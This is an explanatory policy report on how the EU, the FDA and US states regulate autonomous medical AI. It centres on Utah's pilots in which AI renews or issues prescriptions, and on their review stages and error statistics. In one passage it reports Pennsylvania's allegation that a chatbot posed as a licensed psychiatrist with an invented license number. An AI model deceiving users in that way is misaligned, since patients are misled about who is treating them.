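The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out a duty of human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

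- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

None of this requires a person to approve each result. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 usually requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medical devices. Oversight must also suit the system's "level of autonomy", which suggests that lawmakers expected some high-risk systems to act with little supervision. A hospital could therefore probably comply by having a human on the loop, who monitors ChestLink's reports and can switch it off.

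A quick sign-off is neither necessary nor enough for the oversight that Article 14 describes. A radiologist who approves a hundred reports in five minutes can't notice an anomaly in images she never looked at, so her signature doesn't provide that oversight. The maker may still have met its duty by giving her the means to check. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between makers and users. The maker has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the hospital decides how many cases they get per hour. Awareness may not help much, since training in AI didn't protect physicians from planted errors.

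These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. A package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's summary gives the new dates as August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The rules could change again before then, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

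### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision can use health data only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and the patient must have suitable safeguards in both cases. If the decision is based on consent, these safeguards include the right to have a person step in and the right to contest the result.

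A normal X-ray report may not be such a decision, because it goes to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and that doctor decides what to do about the patient's cough. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could cover an AI's report if doctors nearly always act on it.

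A quick sign-off would probably not count as human involvement here either. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If no such person considers the case, the decision is still solely automated, even if someone signs it. A hospital that wants an AI to act alone is therefore in a stronger legal position if it asks patients for explicit consent and offers a human review on request.

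### The FDA and AI that acts alone

The FDA has no general rule against autonomous AI, and it authorized the diabetic eye exam in 2018. It is much more cautious about generative AI. By September 2026 it had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI.

Software from UpDoc seems to contradict this. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared it to talk to patients between appointments and adjust their medication within limits set by their clinician. The tracker calls it the first cleared device in which a large language model interacts with patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs behind it, which may be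 why the FDA doesn't count the software as generative AI. The software is also not fully autonomous, since a clinician sets the limits.

American law gives companies a reason to keep a clinician involved. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Goodman and Morgan (2026) note in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that the FDA relaxed its requirements for such tools further on January 6, 2026. Software that acts alone can't use this exemption. A company can therefore reach the market faster by presenting its product as decision support, even if doctors follow its recommendations without thinking.

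In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It proposes rating each function by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. In the paper's examples, an AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Advice alone, such as telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department, can also rank high, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating.

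This approach is more sensible than a single rule for all autonomous AI because it ties the evidence a company must provide to the possible harm. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency took comments until October 19, 2026. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

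The FDA has mostly stayed out of regulating AI that prescribes. Utah waived its own rules so that AI can renew prescriptions, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). An article from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, argues that such software meets the FDA's definition of a device. If the agency changes its mind, a company offering this software has no authorization to rely on.

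Congress could settle the question but hasn't. Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes the AI and the FDA approves it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It has not become law.

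### States that require a person

Without a federal framework, states write their own rules. Legislatures introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

The strictest laws concern therapy. Illinois led in August 2025 with a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce a treatment plan they haven't reviewed. Manatt Health reports that Colorado and Maine adopted much the same rules in 2026.

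These laws require more than human oversight. A therapist who read every message a chatbot exchanged with her clients would probably still break them, because the AI would be talking to the clients directly. An Illinois therapist could not legally have provided the chatbot Kai to the students in its Israeli trial.

Federal permission doesn't override such a ban. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products without first getting them authorized. One participant, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that delivers CBT by phone. The exemption covers only device law, so a state can still forbid those calls.

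The bans also miss much of people's use of AI for mental health, because general-purpose chatbots mostly don't claim to offer therapy. About one in ten American adults has used AI for mental health support or to talk through personal concerns, according to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026). When a chatbot does claim a license, a state may be able to use older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania took action against Character Technologies, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychiatrist with an invented license number. The state argues that the company itself practiced medicine without a license. As of Manatt's summer update, no court had ruled on the claim.

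Lawmakers have set narrower limits for health insurers, which can generally still let an AI approve a request. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 that stop insurers from denying coverage by AI alone.

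This split requires a human check on denials, where a mistake hurts the patient, and lets quick approvals go through without one. Its weakness is that a doctor can sign off on a denial without reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of a computer system. A law that requires a doctor's decision does little for patients unless it also requires the doctor to look at the case.

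### Who pays when no clinician does the work

Even a lawful, autonomous AI needs someone to pay for it. Medicare calculates most of its fees by adding up the clinician's work, the practice's costs and malpractice insurance. If no clinician does any work, the first part is zero. Medicare also pays for office visits only when a recognized kind of practitioner provides them, which excludes an AI.

Separate billing codes for AI are still rare. As of January 2026, Medicare's physician fee schedule had 26 codes for clinical AI, of which only three were permanent, according to Manatt Health. The rest are temporary and used mainly to collect data on how often clinicians use the tools. Some states also restrict payment by law. Colorado, for example, now prohibits insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI performs.

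Paying for results instead of visits removes the need for a clinician in each case. ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that began in July 2026, pays for managing chronic conditions and ties the money to patients' outcomes. It pays at most $180 to $360 per patient per year, so little that Manatt expects participants to rely heavily on automation. This form of payment could push clinics to replace clinicians with AI even if the rules on autonomy stay the same. It could also do so before the evidence is good enough, because a clinic that loses money on every phone call its staff handle has a reason to trust the software.

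The Trump administration wants to go further. On November 13, 2026, the agency that runs Medicare published a roadmap suggesting that AI could provide parts of Medicare's annual wellness visits. The roadmap would judge AI by whether it is "better than today" and replace state rules with a national standard. The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) stresses that the document is aspirational and not binding. The roadmap cites Microsoft's 2025 figures as evidence of what AI can do, but the physicians in that comparison couldn't look anything up, so it isn't a fair measure of care today.

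### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Device approval suits software with one fixed purpose. A language model that takes a history, suggests a diagnosis and recommends treatment is harder to test that way, because nobody can try every possible conversation. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose a different system in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), published in JAMA. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether AI alone will give the best care, so their agreement here carries some weight. The proposal covers AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, using a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

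1. The AI takes the three exams that American doctors must pass for a license, plus any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human test-taker.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, and clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately with a set number of patients.
3. It receives a license for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician. It hands over serious cases and anything outside its scope.
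4. The license expires after one or two years, and renewal depends on continued monitoring.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developer fees. The office would certify each AI, and states would have to accept the result. States would keep control over scope of practice, supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage. The clinic would have to test the AI on its own patients and report harm.

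In an earlier proposal, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) also treat AI as something to license. Under a follow-up from the same institute, state medical boards would handle continuing oversight and the FDA would keep its role before a product goes on sale, Pearson reports in *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*.

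Some states may act before Congress does. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would have states license AI services, with separate categories for informational and autonomous services. It also declares that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians. Idaho and Iowa considered bills based on the institute's proposals in 2026, but neither passed before the legislatures adjourned. The institute has its own interest in such laws, because its backer, the investor Joe Lonsdale, is also a main funder of Certuma, which wants to sell an independent AI doctor.

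Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, raise two difficulties with licensing AI: deciding who is responsible and ensuring that regulators have enough expertise. A doctor who loses a license loses a livelihood, but when an AI loses one, someone has to decide whether to penalize the developer, the clinic or both.

The exams are also a weak test of whether an AI can work with patients. The Spokesman-Review describes a study in which 1,200 volunteers acted out medical scenarios with chatbots. The conversations identified the right condition only 34% of the time, although AI systems had already passed medical licensing exams. Those chatbots are now old, but the proposal still needs its second step because questioning a confused patient is different from answering an exam question. That step is hard to carry out because it requires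 clinicians to review cases, and the clinic has hardly any. Reviewers elsewhere could do the work online, but someone would have to pay them.

Unlike a doctor, a licensed AI system can also change overnight, because the company behind its underlying language model can update it. The system that passed the exams may then behave differently under the same license. The FDA's discussion paper raises this problem for devices and suggests repeating the original tests after a change. A licensing office would need a similar rule so that its license doesn't cover a version it never tested.

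### What it costs to require a human every time

If an AI is accurate enough, requiring a person to decide every case makes care less accurate. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an imagined AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Over 100,000 cases, the reviewer from the earlier examples would raise its errors from 100 to 1,049. No AI has shown that accuracy across ordinary medical practice, but a law requiring review would still apply if one did.

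The rule also limits access. Bergman argues that AI which only helps clinicians can let a workforce handle more cases but can't make up a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because each case still needs a doctor. In an article by Klenske, the radiologist Saurabh Jha raises a similar objection about chest X-rays, asking what use the AI is if a radiologist must check every image.

Legislators still have good reasons to require that a licensed professional decide. They have to write one law for products that differ enormously. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes a comparison of four generative models in which the share of acceptable X-ray reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with invented findings from 5% to 55%. A legislature could set a minimum accuracy instead, but it would have to choose the number. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asks whether 95% would be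 good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%, and says nobody knows. Requiring a professional to decide avoids that question and relies on licensing boards and malpractice law that already exist.

Political pressure works in the same direction. A death caused by an AI has a named victim and makes the news, while a patient who gets sicker on a waiting list rarely does. Emanuel concedes that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". Doctors also lobby through established organizations, while the people who would benefit from an AI service that doesn't exist yet can't organize around it.

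A permanent requirement creates a serious problem by blocking the evidence that could justify lifting it, because no clinic may test whether an AI is safe alone. A legislature can avoid this by allowing supervised exceptions or by making the requirement expire unless legislators vote to renew it. Vermont's 2026 law on mental health care requires a professional but exempts services that are part of a study approved by an ethics or privacy board.

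## How is Utah handing prescription tasks to AI?

Utah lets AI prescribe some drugs by making supervised exceptions to its licensing rules. Each exception covers one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time, and the state collects data on the results. Doctronic, a New York startup, got the first exception in health care, for an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Doctors were supposed to approve every renewal at first, then review them after they were issued, and eventually check only a sample. In July 2026, about seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to write new prescriptions, but only for acne creams and gels.

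### What the state waived

Pharmacists can dispense refills that a prescriber has already authorized, but once those run out, generally only a licensed prescriber can renew the prescription. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello points out that cost or distance keeps many patients from seeing a doctor for a renewal, and that doctors who renew by email do the work unpaid. Many prescriptions for chronic conditions also change little over the years, which makes renewal a natural task to hand over to AI.

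Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run such tests. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it agrees, and here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

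Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor who has no contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry a doctor's name even if no doctor decided to issue it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that the name puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Once the AI issues renewals itself, that will mean little more than that a patient has someone to sue, because the doctor may never have seen the case and the division has agreed not to discipline the doctor for that role.

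### How a renewal works

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The process has five steps:

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company confirms the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
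4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent lab tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. It must hand over the case if the patient's condition is complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing a problem. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

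The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including vitamin D, melatonin, cholesterol pills, antidepressants, birth control and apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. Calling the whole list "routine" hides a wide range of risk, because a mistaken renewal rarely matters for a vitamin but can be fatal for a blood thinner.

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent care visits, whose authors included the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The study is weak evidence about renewals because urgent care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, whereas a renewal requires judging whether a long-term drug still suits the patient.

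### Three stages of review

The agreement reduces human review as cases accumulate:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewals itself, and doctors review every one afterward.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In the second stage, the AI goes from supporting the doctor to replacing the doctor. A doctor who finds a mistake at that stage can still call the patient, but the patient may already be taking the pills.

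The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

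Utah originally allowed Doctronic's whole pilot to leave its first stage after 250 prescriptions. The state later required 250 for each group of medications, and the office still has to approve each move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The state should make clear which rule applies.

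### The first results

Five months of results appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these handovers were overcautious. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

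| | AI recommended renewal | AI passed the case to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agreed | 655 | 193 |
| Doctor disagreed | 65 (wanted more information) | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

If the AI already worked at the third stage, doctors would handle the 280 cases it passed to them and a sample of 36 to 72 others, or about a third of all requests. This would save doctors considerable time, but the AI would issue about 65 renewals per 1,000 that a doctor would have held back to learn more.

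The 91% figure overstates how well the AI spotted problems. Doctors thought that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the AI let 65 of those through, so it caught about 75% of them. It still did better than software that approved every request, which would have caught none.

These 65 cases may not have been dangerous. In a status report about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that Doctronic itself had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published risk scale and placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

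Agreement with a doctor is also a limited test of safety. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. The doctors reviewed a recommendation the AI had already made, which could bias them toward accepting it, and Utah's agreement with the company doesn't require independent reviewers. The figures also don't measure what happened to patients after they took the drugs.

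State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defense of the 91% figure, because renewals involve judgment and some disagreement is normal. But it means that one doctor's opinion is an unreliable measure of whether a renewal was right. Legion's pass mark also looks odd, since a second doctor might well fail to meet it.

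### What 250 clean cases can prove

If doctors fill a review quota of *n* randomly chosen cases and find no serious error, the AI's true rate of serious errors is probably no higher than 3/*n*. At any higher rate, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Cases without a serious error | Serious errors could still be as common as | Errors in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
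|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But 250 cases without a serious error aren't enough to distinguish an excellent system from one that seriously harms one patient in a hundred. If doctors find one serious error in the 250, the upper limit on the true rate rises to about 1.9%.

The limit also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the true error rate could be as high as 2.4% even after 250 clean reviews. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 cases average little more than one per drug, so the clean run would mostly reflect the common, safe ones. The change to 250 per medication group is therefore an improvement. The original drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic. If the state uses these as its groups, doctors will check at least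 2,250 prescriptions before every class has moved to the next stage.

A fixed quota still doesn't depend on how bad an error would be. Serious mistakes might never reach a rate of 1.2% with vitamins, but nobody would accept that rate for blood thinners. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the state would need 3,000 cases without a serious mistake for those drugs alone.

The third stage is better at measuring errors than at stopping them. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error each month. Doctors who review a 10% sample would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the year's 12 errors, and a 5% sample would give them a 46% chance. By then up to 12 patients could have been harmed, so the program also depends on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

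### The board asks the state to stop

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the AI office to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, said in AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the message to the board had been, "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it". The board wrote that each renewal requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

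The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The directors of the licensing division and the AI office argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor approved every renewal. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

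Their main argument works only for the first stage. The board objected to letting an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's judgment, which is what the later stages do. The state could reasonably continue the supervised stage to gather evidence, but that evidence would still have to justify moving to the next stage.

The board compared the AI program with how renewals should work, while the state compared it with how they often work now. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can also give an emergency refill based only on dispensing records.

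A fair test of the AI compares it with the care patients actually get. However, the office admitted that its examples were imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing information also matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's AI handles.

### How much of the patient's record does the AI need?

Surescripts can show that a patient filled a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug. It doesn't reliably show that the patient's kidneys have since worsened, which may make the dose unsafe. It can also miss a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The patient's medical record is more likely to contain these facts.

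The office considered three policies. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or have the patient attend one free telehealth visit, which would start a new record. It could have Doctronic recommend these steps but still renew prescriptions for patients who declined and record their reasons. Or it could leave the rules unchanged. It chose to have Doctronic recommend the steps, mainly because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

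That figure overstates how many people a strict rule would have kept out. People without a regular doctor could still have used the service after one free telehealth visit, so the rule would have excluded only those who refused the visit or couldn't attend. The office also reasoned that a strict rule would add little safety because doctors already checked every renewal, but that reasoning no longer holds once those checks stop.

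The office also argued that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine lab tests. But in the same memorandum it proposed that patients have current lab results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and get blood tests within 30 days of first renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. The list was evidently riskier than the office assumed.

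Its specific changes were more convincing. They included questions about bleeding before every blood thinner renewal, a doctor's visit after about 90 days, and limits on steroid pills. The state has since removed two drugs, the headache medicine butalbital and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), which supports the pilot, argues that the program defines responsibility in advance. When the think tank published this in March, Doctronic's terms still limited the company's liability.

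### What outside critics want

Mello objects that the state had little evidence before the launch and no plan for an independent evaluation, though she doesn't dismiss the pilot. She also thinks patients could lose a useful visit, because doctors use renewals to check on other health problems. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician can work out whether the drug caused it.

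A patient who would otherwise have made that visit may lose a checkup, while one who would have run out of pills can stay on treatment. The state cites an estimate that failure to take medication contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year, but people also skip pills because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which quicker renewals won't fix. The state would have to ask users what they would have done otherwise, and track whether they keep taking their drugs, to learn which group is larger. In its early status report, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

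Eric Bressman, who has proposed licensing AI much as states license doctors, doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he told AP that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. According to a letter from the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), Sara Gerke and colleagues go further in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, arguing that monitoring treatment and adjusting doses are core medical functions better suited to licensed professionals.

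Public Citizen backed the call for suspension in May. It wants a clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances, and it warns that pressure to work fast can turn such reviews into rubber stamps. But requiring a review of every case could itself lead to rubber-stamping, because attention slips when someone reads hundreds of mostly routine renewals. Its request for records of every override is more useful, because they would show whether a reviewer ever disagrees with the AI.

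The state has acted on several of these criticisms. It has started an independent evaluation, published some results and put Mello on its health care AI advisory group. It now also presents proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them.

### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI can choose a new treatment, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the patient photographs their face from five angles, and the AI scores the acne, picks a drug from a short list and sends the prescription to a pharmacist. It can choose only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin, not pills. It must refuse or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne, and failing to do so counts as missing a "hard stop".

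| Pilot | What the AI may issue | Review before the prescription goes out | Condition for the next stage | Review afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | State approval; no pass mark in the signed agreement | Every case for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | More than 98% agreement, then more than 99% | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample |
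| Nolla Health | New and renewed prescriptions for acne creams and gels | First 100 patients, each checked by two doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly review of every case, then at least 10% a month |

Press accounts differ on the details of Nolla's schedule. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) mentions one reviewing doctor and gives 400 patients for the weekly stage. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical advisor puts that stage at about 500. The state and Holland & Knight both describe two doctors in the first stage. A second doctor is a useful safeguard because two reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors would together catch three-quarters.

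Even if no serious error turns up in the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The hard stops are harder to test, because only patients who should be refused can test them. If 10 of the 100 are pregnant or otherwise ineligible and the AI stops all 10, it could still be missing about a quarter of such patients in general. Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its chief medical advisor, but patients who answer questions at home may leave out things that test cases include. The state could test the hard stops better by sending in many test patients who should be refused.

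Even so, the acne pilot may be safer than some renewals. The most likely side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas a renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Whether a prescription is new therefore doesn't predict its risk well. The pilot's main added risk is misdiagnosis, because other skin conditions can look like acne, but weekly check-ins should reveal some of those mistakes.

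The state also improved the terms for Nolla's pilot. Nolla was the first company to meet the medical licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. Under the state's rules for this kind of pilot, severe reactions must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking every prescription until the problem is resolved.

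### Scope creep

Mello warns of *scope creep*, in which a company expands or changes an AI after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the AI working alone a year later may not be the version that doctors checked. The signed agreement doesn't require the company to repeat the first stage after such a change.

The companies also want to do more. Nolla's chief medical advisor hopes to treat patients from age 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told AP he foresees AI handling many routine medical tasks, including ordering tests. Each extension may look small, but together they could take AI from renewing blood pressure pills to running a clinic without anyone having decided that it should.

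The program has also grown. Besides Nolla, the state approved August AI in October 2026 to renew about 148 drugs for chronic conditions, and Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor therapy. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also signed framework agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which let their departments propose more pilots. The medical board has been asked to help assess about 40 new proposals.

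So far, Utah's terms have become stricter in some respects as the program has grown. Later agreements include pass marks, outside evaluators and earlier consultation, which the first agreement lacked. Each agreement covers one named product, and the state can end it at any time. The state will face a harder decision when a company with thousands of regular users asks to continue and the data are merely adequate.

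The first year of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026, before any published sign that a medication group had moved past the first stage. The state can extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time. According to its FAQ that month, extensions are not automatic, and the office decides whether to grant them. Nolla launched on October 5, with two doctors checking each prescription for its first 100 patients.
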